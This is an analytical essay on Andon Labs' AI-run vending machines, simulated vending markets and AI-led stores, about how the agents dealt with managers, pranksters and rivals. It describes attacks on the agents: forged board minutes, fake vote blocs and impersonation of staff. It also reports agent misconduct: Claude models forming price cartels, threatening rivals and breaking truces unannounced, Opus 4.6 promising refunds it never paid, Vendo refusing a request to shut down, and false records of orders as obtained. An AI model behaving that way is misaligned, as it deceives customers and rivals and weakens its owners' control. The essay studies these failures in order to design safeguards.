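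Two of the study's other results apply more easily to a shop. About 93% of all the conversations ended in a deal, so a shop that counts completed sales as success would miss cases where one agent has stopped representing its client. Stronger prompts reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, even when they told the customer's agent outright that the hotel's revenue was not its concern. Requiring some replies in a fixed structure brought the problem's rate down to 9%. For Seymour, that could mean a short form with the item's cost, the proposed price and a yes or no, and a rule against reopening the request without a new fact to enter.

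### Months of obedience

By late August 2025, one chief executive and two operations agents had worked together for months. Andon Labs had not seen an operations agent try to overrule or sidestep a decision from above, and it called relations among the three surprisingly stable.

This is good news for an owner who fears a mutiny, but it is much weaker evidence about the agents' aims. Workers with different priorities may still obey, as most human employees do, and workers have little reason to rebel against a manager that approves nearly everything they ask for. Andon Labs was also looking for a power struggle, but two agents can disagree for months about what a loyal customer deserves without either trying to take control.

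Sidestepping is also hard to see in a log, because it often consists of the worker not sending a message. When Claudius offered an employee a job as a security guard without consulting Seymour, the agents' own channel may have looked normal. A reader would have had to compare the customer's thread with that channel to notice that a request was missing, which is hard to do from a short excerpt of the log. Software could easily list every promise to a customer that has no matching approval.

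The guard's job does not show diverging aims either. Claudius appears to have forgotten the rule or not thought of it in time. When a colleague objected, it mentioned that it needed approval. An agent set on getting its own way would more likely have argued or not mentioned its boss.

### The order that arrived too late

Backlund's account from June 2026 describes a different relationship. The two agents, by then on a newer model, had divided the work between new projects and everyday requests. Agents that no longer decide the same cases have fewer chances to disagree, so a log with few disagreements may mean that they now have the same priorities, or just that nobody has asked both of them the same question.

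They still clashed over purchases. A few weeks before the interview, Seymour claimed full control of the situation and told Claudius to leave an online order alone. Claudius's cheerful report that it had placed the order appeared right after that message, and Seymour complained that Claudius had disobeyed for the third time.

Backlund told Latent Space that Claudius had already started the checkout and did not read its boss's order until it was too late, although the sequence of Slack messages makes it look as if Claudius openly defied the order. Both agents wanted the shop to have the item. They disagreed only about who should complete the purchase, and Claudius may not have known about the disagreement when it did so. On the four-part test, the episode is a clash over tasks and does not reach the level of conflicting decisions.

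The complaint that this was the third time is harder to dismiss, but the founders did not describe the earlier cases. Claudius may have read the two earlier orders and ignored them, which would suggest a pattern, or it may have read them late as well, which would suggest a recurring software fault. There may also have been fewer than three cases, because these agents have often put false numbers and events in their messages.

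Three timestamps from the full log could settle each case: when Seymour sent the order, when the order entered Claudius's context window, and when Claudius confirmed the purchase. Slack shows the first and roughly the last. The second is decisive because a message can sit in a channel for minutes while an agent clicks through a shop's website. If Claudius confirmed the purchase after the order entered its context window, it disobeyed. An owner who wants to judge agents by their logs needs software that records when each agent received a message as well as when somebody sent it.

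Seymour's behavior in the quarrel may be more telling than Claudius's. The 2025 Seymour let Claudius change its mind, but this one stood by its order and reproached Claudius for breaking it. Petersson said that the founders half expected it to fire Claudius. The newer model may be better at staying in a strict role. But Seymour was defending its authority over a purchase, with no customer in the conversation to plead hardship. The incident therefore doesn't show whether it would now protect the profit margin, and it could still be making the same lenient decisions in a sterner tone.

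### What the refusals could still reveal

Judging by the published evidence, the Seymour and Claudius of 2025 had no lasting difference in aims. They sometimes differed at first but then converged. Nobody has documented a series of cases in which both agents knew the same facts and kept choosing differently. There is almost no evidence about the 2026 pair.

The main reason for doubt is that Seymour refused a hundred or more requests. These refusals are the only sign that it ever resisted Claudius, and neither company has said when they happened or what they were about. If Seymour was refusing the same kinds of favour in its last month as in its first, the prompt had given it a distinct aim, but it acted on that aim too rarely to be much use. If the refusals came mostly in the first weeks, or early in conversations where Seymour later agreed, then Claudius wore it down.

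A new shop could collect better evidence from the first day. Its software could ask the manager and worker for separate decisions on the same request before they talk, then record what they agree on. If the first answers differ in the same direction month after month, the two roles are producing different aims. If they differ and the final decisions nearly always follow the worker's, the manager has its own aim but gives it up in conversation, and the owner should shorten their conversations and keep the manager.

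## Customers who attacked the chain of command

Most customers who wanted a bargain argued about the price, but a few tried to change who was in charge of the shop, or who the agents believed was in charge. This kind of attack can cost a shop far more. If a shop has $1,000 of stock, a customer who haggles might get a $5 discount, but one who persuades both agents that everything is now free can take the whole stock.

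### Electing a chief executive by accident

The first attack came before the new chief executive, Seymour Cash, had started work. Andon Labs asked Claudius to hold a vote on the chief executive's name. Petersson told Latent Space that the voting thread ran to hundreds of messages and that Claudius had no idea what to do.

According to Anthropic, an employee named Mihir proposed naming the chief executive "Big Dawg", and a colleague told Claudius that their entire part of the company had voted for the name. Claudius accepted this without evidence. The colleague then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius seems to have confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, because it announced that Mihir had won the job.

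Petersson tells the story differently.

| | Written account, December 2025 | Petersson's recollection, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The false bloc of votes | One employee's whole part of the company | All 164,000 employees of Apple, on the supposed word of Tim Cook |
| How a person became chief executive | Claudius appeared to confuse the name with the job | A man told Claudius that the vote was about the job, and got his friends to vote for him |
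| How it ended | The project's overseers took control back and gave it to Seymour | The man resigned the next day |

Both versions may be true. The hundreds of messages could have included two false voting blocs, and the overseers may have played a part in the resignation. Petersson had already told the Apple story to The Cognitive Revolution in August 2025, with the same number of votes. He said then that he didn't remember the exact wording, and he didn't mention a human chief executive. In 2026 he couldn't recall where the name Seymour Cash came from. The written account is probably more reliable on how the episode ended.

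The right fix depends on how the man got the job, which is disputed. If Claudius confused the two questions by itself, it had lost track of its task, and software that repeated the question above every count might have been enough. If a voter told Claudius what the vote was about, Claudius let a candidate change the question, and the next message might have overridden a reminder.

The false votes were easier to prevent, because a poll that allowed one vote per Slack account would have rejected both blocs without anyone having to judge who was honest. Claudius called the Apple bloc revolutionary for democracy. A host of the Latent Space podcast put Anthropic's staff at about 4,000 in 2026, so the bloc was about 41 times the size of the whole company.

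No manager checked the result, since the vote was about the manager. In Anthropic's account, people corrected it. They had already planned to give Seymour the post, and they could install Seymour despite Claudius's announcement because they controlled the software. Neither account describes a decision the human chief executive made during his short time in office.

Andon Labs mentions another agent that created its own board of directors and appointed a trusted customer as chairman. The firm doesn't say whether the customer asked for the post or ever used it, or whether this agent had a manager. An agent that does this is unlikely to be good at noticing when someone else makes up a board.

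### The newsroom's board of directors

Anthropic gave The Wall Street Journal's newsroom a shop in late 2025 to test the phase one and phase two arrangements in a hostile setting that it didn't control.

The agent started with $1,000 and could place individual orders of up to $80, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Backlund had described a similar plan to The Cognitive Revolution that August. He said Andon Labs would set a limit once the agents could buy things by themselves, and then see what happened.

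A limit on each order doesn't cap total spending. Thirteen orders of $80 come to $1,040, enough to empty the account without breaking the rule. The limit also doesn't protect goods already on the shelf, which an agent can give away without ordering anything.

While Claudius worked alone, it gave away items the reporters had persuaded it to buy, including a live betta fish, bottles of wine and a PlayStation 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports that Claudius justified the console as marketing. A PlayStation 5 costs several hundred dollars, so either somebody must have approved the order separately or the limit didn't apply to it. PYMNTS doesn't say which. If a person approved it, the human check failed too, unless that person allowed it for the sake of the test.

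Seymour stopped the giveaways for a time after it arrived. Then a reporter produced the forged company papers. According to TechEBlog, a technology blog that retells the newsroom's story, the papers listed the business's purpose as bringing joy to the office. They also included minutes of a board meeting that never took place, where the supposed directors had halted sales and removed Seymour's authority. Claudius passed the papers on to Seymour, and soon everything was free again.

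Accounts differ on how hard Seymour resisted. The Decoder says both agents accepted the resolution without question, while TechEBlog says it started an argument between them. Joanna Stern, who wrote the Journal's story, reported that Seymour accepted the board's decision after talking it over with Claudius. Hers is the first-hand account, and it fits how Backlund remembers Seymour giving way in Anthropic's shop.

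None of the three describes Seymour checking the papers with anyone except Claudius. Asking Claudius could not have exposed the forgery, because Claudius knew only what was in the papers. Andon Labs, which ran the agents, could have told Seymour at once that there was no such board.

Seymour also had a reason to doubt the board's decision without asking anybody. Its authority came from the instructions and tools that Andon Labs had given it, so a board that wanted to remove that authority would presumably have had Andon Labs change them. Instead, the decision came in a document from a customer, passed on by the shopkeeper whose spending Seymour was supposed to control. A human manager might have believed the document too, but most would have called someone before giving up their job.

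In Anthropic's shop, Seymour had told Claudius that all financial decisions needed the chief executive's approval. The case shows a gap in this kind of rule, which covers prices and purchases but not who may suspend the chief executive. If software had blocked every sale below cost, the snacks could have stayed at full price even if the forged papers had removed Seymour.

Blind spots shared by the two agents may have contributed. Nobody has reported giving the same papers to a manager running on another company's model, so the newsroom trial can't show whether such a manager would have done better.

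Backlund's experience with the early shop suggests another explanation. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Claude usually resisted a trick that took one or two messages, but believed a story every time somebody built it up over ten or more. Seymour, the manager, might have been fooled the same way even though it didn't go through the customer's messages itself, because it had long conversations with Claudius. If Claudius retells the customer's story and keeps arguing for it, the manager also hears the story over many messages.

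#### What the newsroom lost

It is unclear how much the shop lost. PYMNTS reports that it ended more than $1,000 in the red, and The Decoder reports losses of more than $1,000. The shop started with $1,000, so a loss of $1,050 would leave it $50 in debt, while ending $1,050 in the red would mean it had lost $2,050.

Stern also reports that the shop was more than $1,000 in the red before Seymour arrived. The total is therefore a poor measure of what the forged papers cost, and nobody has published the loss for the days after Seymour accepted them. Wilkins reports in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that the team ended the trial after three weeks.

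PYMNTS reports that Petersson later told NBC News the earlier vending agents hadn't understood how close they were to bankruptcy and had kept buying. Putting an accurate bank balance at the top of every message would have been easy to try before adding a manager.

### A false colleague and a $5 MacBook

Andon Labs' Slack software showed its agents only the names of the people writing to them. Some customers used this to pose as an Andon Labs employee and convinced an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. Andon Labs says no order went out, because a person still had to complete every purchase.

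The firm doesn't say whether this agent had a manager. A manager that relied on the worker's account would have been told that a member of staff wanted cheap laptops. If it had opened the original conversation through the same software, it would have seen the same familiar name. Even a careful manager running on a different model could not have told the two people apart, though it might still have objected to the price. Software that identified each account by something other than its name would have let every agent distinguish them.

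The person at the purchasing step didn't need to work out who had sent the messages, because an order for laptops to resell at $5 looks wrong no matter who asks for it. This is a considerable advantage of checking the action instead of the authority behind it, for software as well as for people.

Human review also stopped an agent's email to MIT proposing a licensing partnership. A customer who claimed to have a budget of $1 million had asked the agent to find new language-processing algorithms. The agent signed the email as "Operations Agent" of Vendings and Stuff, the name of Anthropic's shop, so it very probably had a chief executive above it. The excerpt that Andon Labs published doesn't show the agent asking that chief executive or anyone checking whether the customer had the money.

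But a person at the final purchasing step can stop only purchases. The newsroom's snacks were already in the machine when their price went to zero. An owner who wants to prevent this also needs a person or a fixed rule to control price changes. Andon Labs says it will keep people in charge of high-stakes actions until its models and controls can withstand such tricks.

### A later agent that refused a forged letter

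By June 2026 at least one of the firm's agents was harder to fool. Before a conference, about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tested Vendo, an agent meant to buy supplies for attendees, and quickly set about trying to break it. Vendo refused requests for firearms, edible insects and marijuana, which is legal in Arizona, where the conference took place. One editor forged a letter on a hotel's letterhead, mentioning senior Fortune staff, to make a request look official, but Vendo refused that request too.

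The test doesn't show whether newer agents have learned to doubt official-looking papers, because Vendo may have refused the goods and paid no attention to the letter. Petersson's comment afterwards was about how hard it should be to get illegal goods from an AI. Claudius had also refused harmful items in 2025, when it was giving away almost everything else. A better test would attach the forged letter to a harmless request that loses money, such as free snacks for a week.

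A staff member also asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a person, but it refused. Fortune describes this as the moment that gave Petersson pause, and he joked about a self-preservation instinct. A shop's owner must always be able to remove the agent in charge, but a customer shouldn't be able to. Fortune doesn't say whether Vendo would have obeyed the same order from Andon Labs. As of August 2025, Andon Labs had seen no agent refuse a shutdown.

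An owner who only tells agents to be more suspicious may therefore get agents that ignore the owner as well. It would be safer to send real orders through a channel customers can't write to, and to tell both the manager and the worker not to follow orders that arrive any other way. The owner should also be able to stop the agents directly, without their agreement.

### Whether pranksters are a fair test

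Few shops have customers like these. Anthropic's employees build the model they were trying to fool, and the newsroom's reporters had been invited to break theirs. Petersson told Latent Space that the people in that office were a very narrow sample of humanity. Someone buying a drink at a railway station has less time, less skill and no colleagues to impress. Andon Labs saw several attacks on most days at each of its deployments, but an ordinary owner can learn almost nothing from that rate about how many to expect.

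Andon Labs accepts that hostile customers make its tests less realistic, but says they test its systems cheaply and thoroughly. It may move to calmer places if models begin to notice how odd their situation is. Anthropic similarly says that its staff were having fun but also finding flaws that could cause real trouble elsewhere. Their other schemes included buying gold bars below the market price to resell them.

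The reply is strong when applied to attacks on authority. If a manager gives in to hard-luck stories, the damage depends on how many customers tell them, so a shop with honest customers may be able to tolerate the weakness. But if a manager will accept forged minutes as proof that it has been removed, one forger is enough. The forger might be a thief, who, unlike an Anthropic engineer, would have no reason to tell anyone how they did it.

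Customers also behave differently with different agents. Andon Labs installed a machine at xAI run by the company's Grok model. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that people there found it harder to trick and may have tried more sophisticated attacks as a result, while Anthropic's staff treated the more emotional Claude like a pet. This was only his impression, but it suggests that the hostility in these trials didn't depend only on who the customers were. Ordinary shoppers who see a colleague get a free PlayStation will probably ask for one too.

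In another way, the offices were easier for the agents than an ordinary shop would be, because the employees who set traps for them also warned them about the onion law and the minimum wage. A shop whose customers never meet and each talk to the agent in private would face fewer pranks, but it would also lose these warnings.

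## Copies as competitors and team-mates in simulated markets

Seymour and Claudius ran the same business and were both told to make it profitable, so they had little to fight over. Andon Labs has also run simulations in which each agent has its own business and can profit at the others' expense. Although a few of these agents have been copies of one model, more often they have been different releases of Claude, which share a maker and much of their training but not their weights. The results show how related models treat each other when they have separate interests.

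### Rival machines at one location

Vending-Bench 2, the year-long version of Andon Labs' vending simulation, still starts a single agent with $500. The score is the agent's final balance, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 in early 2026, according to Futurism, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro made just under $5,500. Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that models now last the whole year every time but still earn far less than the founders think a decent human would.

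In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, the agents run machines at the same location. They buy from the same suppliers, can see each other's stock, and can email and trade with each other. Backlund told Latent Space that a round has four different models, so most rounds don't test copies in the strict sense.

Anthropic printed the Arena's instructions in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. They tell each agent that the others are its competitors and that it should maximise its profits "relative to theirs". According to the instructions, only the most profitable agents will keep operating after a year, and the others "will be shut down".

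The word "relative" in the instructions affects the agents' incentives. Suppose two agents each earn $100 a week, then agree to raise prices and earn $150 each. Both are richer, but neither has gained on the other. If one then undercuts the agreed price and takes most of the customers, it might earn $200 while its rival earns $40, putting it $160 ahead. The instructions therefore give an agent a strong reason to break a price agreement and a weaker reason to make one, although two agents can still use an agreement to beat a third.

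### Team-mates who had to find each other

The round most relevant to copies took place in early 2026. Two agents ran on Zhipu's GLM-5 and two ran on Claude. Each agent had a team-mate, but Andon Labs hid the agents' identities, so each had to work out who its team-mate was. In more than half of the runs, agents teamed up with competitors.

Pairing the agents at random would have worked about as well. Four agents can split into two pairs in three ways, and only one of those matches the actual teams, so random pairing would be wrong in two-thirds of the runs. The comparison is rough, because an agent could also have worked with several partners or with none. Still, the result doesn't suggest that copies recognise each other easily.

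An agent can ally with a rival for reasons other than failing to recognise its team-mate. It might have guessed correctly but preferred a rival with cheaper stock to sell, or it might have believed a rival that claimed to be its team-mate, much as Seymour believed the forged board minutes. Asking each agent in private to name its team-mate before any deal would separate these explanations. Guessing alone would be right a third of the time, so 60 correct answers out of 120 would be good evidence of some recognition.

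Two shops with different owners might run on the same model, and their agents might quietly favour each other. The round makes this worry look less urgent. With the models of early 2026, doing this reliably under hidden names would have been hard, since agents often chose the wrong partner even when finding the right one was their task. Newer models may be better at it, and agents that know each other's identity wouldn't need the skill.

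The same result is a reason not to let agents in one business judge from a message's style whether a colleague sent it. The shop's software can identify which agent sent each message and attach that agent's name.

### Price agreements from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5

The other rounds of 2026 put different models against each other. Each named agent in the table below ran on a different model, but most of the rounds included at least two releases of Claude.

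| Round | Named agents | Claude relatives in competition | Dealings between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | Opus 4.6 recruited all its rivals into a cartel |
| Spring | Early version of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | Mythos Preview made a rival depend on it for stock |
| May | Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than earlier releases |
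| June | Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Fable 5 started every cartel in five runs |
| July | Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | No | Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one |

According to Claude World's summary of Andon Labs' account of the February round, Opus 4.6 organised its cartel without help. The cartel included its own predecessor and a Google model, so members did not need to share a maker. The price of water rose to $3, and Opus 4.6 also sent rivals to expensive suppliers, according to Futurism. Petersson told Latent Space that the model had formed cartels "like 100 different" times and had exploited another agent's desperate situation. He was speaking loosely, not counting runs.

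Mythos Preview went further. It made a competitor dependent on it as a wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off the supply unless it could dictate the competitor's prices. Petersson thought the competitor was another Claude model, which is very probably right because the only rivals Anthropic names are Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Having the same maker and similar training did not protect the weaker agent. Anthropic says Andon Labs tested an early version of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic expects the final version would have behaved at least modestly better.

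The founders told Latent Space that every Anthropic model since Opus 4.6 had behaved this way, while models from OpenAI and Google almost never did. They could not read the reasoning of xAI's Grok well enough to judge it. The trend broke with the next release, for which Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports only price-fixing and some agreements to divide the market, and no deception or power-seeking of the earlier kind.

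Opus 4.8 still competed aggressively, though. In one run, it wondered whether another agent might report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed collusion, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. In another message, it warned a rival that had cut prices that it and an ally had deeper reserves, and that the rival would "bleed out first in a race to the bottom".

Opus 4.8 also lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Judging by the logs, this was because it ran its shop badly, not because it behaved better. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did and paid honest suppliers about twice as much. It also often left its machine mostly empty. The other rounds don't suggest that a model has to cheat to win either. Blockchain News reports that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in April with cleaner tactics.

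Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a partial return to the earlier behavior. In five Arena runs, Fable 5 was the only agent to propose a cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted such invitations, while GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-5.5 may turn down invitations from any model, so these results don't establish that the two Claude models had an affinity for each other. A better test would let Fable 5 choose between several willing partners, some of them copies of itself.

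Andon Labs considered five runs too few and ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a gap at least this wide in either direction would appear about one time in ten, so the difference is suggestive but far from certain. The summary of these runs doesn't identify the other agents, so the counts can't show whether copies of one model collude more readily than different models do.

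Part of the gap may come from how much the models talk. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8. Even after Andon Labs adjusted for that volume, Fable 5's rate of coordinating emails was more than double Opus 4.8's. An owner could reduce the opportunity to coordinate by limiting what agents may send to competitors. But an agent's emails may not reveal its plans. NeuronFeed's summary of the same findings mentions a case in which Fable 5 publicly refused a cartel while privately planning to match the others' prices.

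#### Eleven broken truces

The July round moved the machines to a busy San Francisco street. The agents emailed each other under pseudonyms. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that they knew their rivals were AIs but not which models. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

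Opus 5 broke 11 of the 14 agreements that were broken across all the runs, far more than either rival. It abandoned one deal with Kimi K3 and did not say so for a week, during which both competitors were undercutting it. Eleven broken agreements are hard to attribute to bad luck, but comparing the agents' reliability would also require knowing how many truces each one made, since an agent that breaks eleven of twenty is more reliable than one that breaks two of two.

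Press reports disagree about who did best. Vending Times and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) both say Opus 5 averaged a record $11,182 in the competition, but that figure appears to come from the solo benchmark. TechFeed puts the three Arena balances at about $7,400, $7,000 and $3,200, and TechRepublic also says that GPT-5.6 Sol won.

Over six runs, the winner also paid its customers $655 in refunds, while Opus 5 paid $8.54. If the two had received similar complaints, ignoring them would have saved Opus 5 about $108 a run, which is small compared with a balance of several thousand dollars. Opus 4.6 had promised refunds and then not paid them. Opus 5 mostly ignored the complaints and made no such false promises.

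### What the prompt asked for and what the agents added

The Arena's instructions tell agents to outdo each other, so their rivalry is no evidence that copies or related models develop aims of their own. Andon Labs tested how much the misconduct depended on the prompt's wording. Petersson told Latent Space that models became aggressive when told to care only about profit, and less so as the prompts grew milder. The misconduct stopped when models were told that only ethics counted towards the score, and happened some of the time with prompts in between.

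The agents did invent methods nobody had suggested. Opus 5 set itself up as a wholesaler and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Fable 5 planned something similar, and wrote of locking a rival "into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The agents had been prompted to earn more than their rivals, and controlling a rival's supply is an effective way to do that, so these methods don't show that either agent wanted control for its own sake, which would be alarming.

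A run would show that an agent had developed a new aim only if the agent kept pursuing it after it stopped making money. In one small case that comes close, Opus 4.8 charged much more for a Coke than its competitors did and refused to lower the price even when sales stopped, citing "premium positioning". A strategy meant to make money had apparently become a rule that the agent followed even when it lost money.

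The expensive Coke may simply be the result of forgetting, since an agent that remembers its pricing strategy but not the sales figures behind it will look stubborn. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so the software had to compress its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that this made the model forget things, which fits with its much better results on the solo benchmark at a lower setting.

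Training also shaped behavior that the prompt didn't specify. GPT-5.6 Sol paid refunds although the simulation had no clear penalty for ignoring refund requests. Fable 5 lied to suppliers and fixed prices, but would not commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs guesses that Fable 5's limits depend more on how easily someone could detect an act than on how much harm it does. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had refused to collude because it put honesty above short-term gain. When Opus 4.8 refused, it was usually to avoid punishment.

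The effect of the instructions is the more useful finding for anyone organising several agents. Separate accounts and an order to win were enough to make Claude models exploit one another. Copies of a single model would probably do so too, since belonging to the same model family made little difference, although these rounds didn't test copies. If an owner ranks the AI managers of two branches against each other, one manager may hide a good supplier from the other. Scoring both managers on the combined profit would remove that reason for secrecy, but would make it harder to see which branch is doing well.

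### Whether the agents think it is a game

Agents' misconduct in a simulation may not predict how they would run a real business, because nobody gets hurt in a simulation and the agents often know it. A person who bluffs at poker may be honest at work. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Backlund said that agents behaved even worse when Andon Labs told them outright that they were in a simulation and that their actions affected no one.

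That experiment is good evidence for the objection, because it shows that a model's belief that it is in a simulation can increase misconduct. The Arena may therefore overstate how badly the same models would behave in a real shop. But that belief can't be the whole explanation. In one of the runs where it considered a cartel, Fable 5 had first ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". It later dropped that objection by calling the arrangement "market stabilization".

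In reply, Petersson told Latent Space that he isn't sure models can tell a simulation from real life, and wouldn't want to bet on it. Nobody worries about a person who kills a character in *Grand Theft Auto*, he said, because people know the difference. Backlund added that developers train models in many simulations and often tell them that the setting is real. A model that has learned to distrust such statements might mistake a real shop for another test and treat its customers as if they were simulated.

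The founders are right that an owner shouldn't rely on a model to notice when its actions have real consequences. But the Arena's rates aren't a forecast for real shops, which had almost the opposite problem. Claude agents there gave refunds and credit to nearly anyone with a sad story, while Opus 5 kept almost every dollar in the simulation. The models and instructions were different, and people in an office chat can plead far more persistently than simulated customers.

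The July round also had no working authority. Agents could complain to management by email, but TechRepublic reports that every message got the same automatic reply, that the report "may or may not be acted upon". Nobody intervened. An agent could learn within a few simulated weeks that breaking a truce had no consequence beyond angering a rival. That made the round a harsher test of an agent's character than most shops would be.

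Anthropic's own tests of Opus 5 were more reassuring. TechFeed notes that a few days before Andon Labs published the broken truces, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Both results can be correct, because a standard audit doesn't order a model to win a year-long competition. Anthropic had conceded in the Mythos Preview card that its testing of long contests between agents was still limited.

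A trial with real money could settle part of the argument with little risk. Andon Labs could put two fridges in one office, run them with copies of the same model, and give each copy its own account and the other's email address. A person would approve any price change before it took effect. If the copies still tried to fix the price of Coke for real customers, their behaviour could no longer be explained by the market being simulated.

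## Larger shops with AI leads and human staff

In its launch post for a new shop, quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*, Andon Labs said it was trying something harder because vending machines were too easy for the best models. In April 2026 the firm opened a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, put an AI agent in charge of each, and let the agents hire people. According to the latest reports, neither business has made a profit.

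### A gift shop and a café

The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month for Andon Market, the San Francisco shop, and put $100,000 in a bank account, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). They gave a debit card to Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told it to turn a profit. Luna found painters, advertised jobs and interviewed the applicants. The shop opened on 10 April. By the end of the month, Luna was struggling with the staff schedule and kept ordering candles.

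Three years' rent comes to $270,000, so Luna had to earn most of it. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quoted a reporter from the local news site SFGate who found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. The reporter wrote that the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 and that revenue was far below the cost of the AI's tokens.

The loss is probably larger than that $40,000 drop. Five months' rent is $37,500, and two full-time workers at an assumed $20 an hour would cost about $35,000 over the same period. Together that is more than $70,000, not counting stock or tokens. With sales so low, Andon Labs is probably paying some of the costs from another account.

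The café started with less money. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Andon Labs signed the lease and handed the café to an agent named Mona, and that sales reached 44,000 kronor, about $4,659, in two weeks. Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, hires the staff, orders supplies and sends instructions over Slack, while human baristas make the coffee.

In May, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) reported just over $5,700 in total sales since mid-April. Less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000, and much of the rest had gone to one-time setup costs. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, attributes more of the spending to needless supplies. Setup costs are the more likely explanation, because even thousands of napkins and rubber gloves cost little compared with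 the more than $16,000 spent.

The café took in an average of about $330 a day in its first two weeks, but it now makes fewer than ten sales on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). Ten customers would have to spend $33 each to match the earlier average. On many of those days, Mona's tokens cost as much as the café takes in, or more.

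Suppose instead that ten customers spend $8 each and the tokens cost $80. The AI manager would be cheap by Swedish standards, but the café would have nothing left for baristas, rent or coffee beans. A human manager would probably cost more and face the same shortage of customers, though a good one might attract more.

| | Andon Market, San Francisco | Andon Café, Stockholm |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in charge | Luna | Mona |
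| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Google's Gemini |
| Opening | 10 April 2026 | Mid-April 2026 |
| Starting money | $100,000 | Just over $21,000 |
| Human staff | Two full-time workers at the start | Baristas |
| Latest trading report | September: $60,000 left and no profit | November: fewer than ten sales on most days |

### What the lead agent leads

Lukas Petersson described the structure of these businesses to Fortune in June 2026. In each one, a lead agent acts as a "mechanical CEO", and sub-agents handle procurement, customer communications and logistics. In Project Vend, Andon Labs added Seymour Cash to restrain a shopkeeper that was already running the shop, whereas a lead agent that divides up the work among sub-agents may never check it.

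Fortune does not say whether the sub-agents run on the same model as their lead, or whether the lead reviews an order before a sub-agent places it. The passages that Feedbagel and other sites quote from Andon Labs' posts about the two businesses don't mention sub-agents. So neither business is evidence for or against having a manager run on the same model as its workers.

Luna's own statements add little. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post for Andon Market's website 13 days after the shop opened, Luna lists a phone system "through Wren" among its tools. Wren might be a sub-agent or just software. Luna told Sherwood News that it was Claude but couldn't see every detail of how Andon Labs ran it, so it may not know which model answers the phone. Andon Labs' agents have also made up tools before, which is a reason to check such lists against the software.

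In the post, Luna writes that it makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. That week it had ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, agreed to sell local art on consignment and changed the staff schedule, all without prior approval. When a checkout tool broke, it told "the Board", presumably people at Andon Labs. Luna therefore decides for itself when to involve its superiors, as Claudius did with Seymour. It can report a broken tool because the tool stops working, but it gets no error message when it orders too many candles.

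There is still a good argument for sub-agents. Vendo, the agent that bought supplies for Fortune's conference, lost track of several orders when dozens of requests arrived at once. It recorded items as obtained when they weren't, then rushed to order everything the night before. Petersson said such an agent is very good at a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at a time. Giving each agent one kind of task should help. But a lead that relied on Vendo's notes would have wrongly counted those items as obtained, so it would still need to see the suppliers' confirmations.

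### Seventeen late shifts

In August 2026 Luna recommended dismissing a shop worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Headlines presented this as an AI firing a person, but events were less dramatic in the conversation logs described in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It noticed the worker's lateness, gave a series of warnings and arranged extra training, but for months it took no action on the worker's contract. Andon Labs eventually stepped in, asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules, and then asked whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended ending the worker's employment. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

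Losing track of the policy was a fairly mild memory failure, because the policy was still in storage and Luna found it when asked. The months of delay were also a failure of supervision. Until Andon Labs compared the attendance record with the policy, no person or agent above Luna had done so, or at least none had acted on the result.

A second copy of Claude might well have caught this mistake. Luna needed a prompt to look for the policy, not better judgment, and a copy could have supplied one by asking once a week which written rules applied to recent events. A manager like Seymour, working mainly from reports, might have missed the mistake because it would have read about warnings and training and concluded that Luna was handling the problem. Software that counted late arrivals and showed Luna the policy after the third would be cheaper than a second copy or a manager.

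Memory may not be the whole explanation, though. Pandey (2026) concludes in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that agents have difficulty acting without a direct prompt. Luna may also have been lenient. It wrote in its April post that it could technically fire people but would first work with them if their performance became a problem, which is what it did. An owner could separate these causes by keeping the policy in the agent's system prompt, where it can't get lost, and seeing whether the agent then acts on it without being asked.

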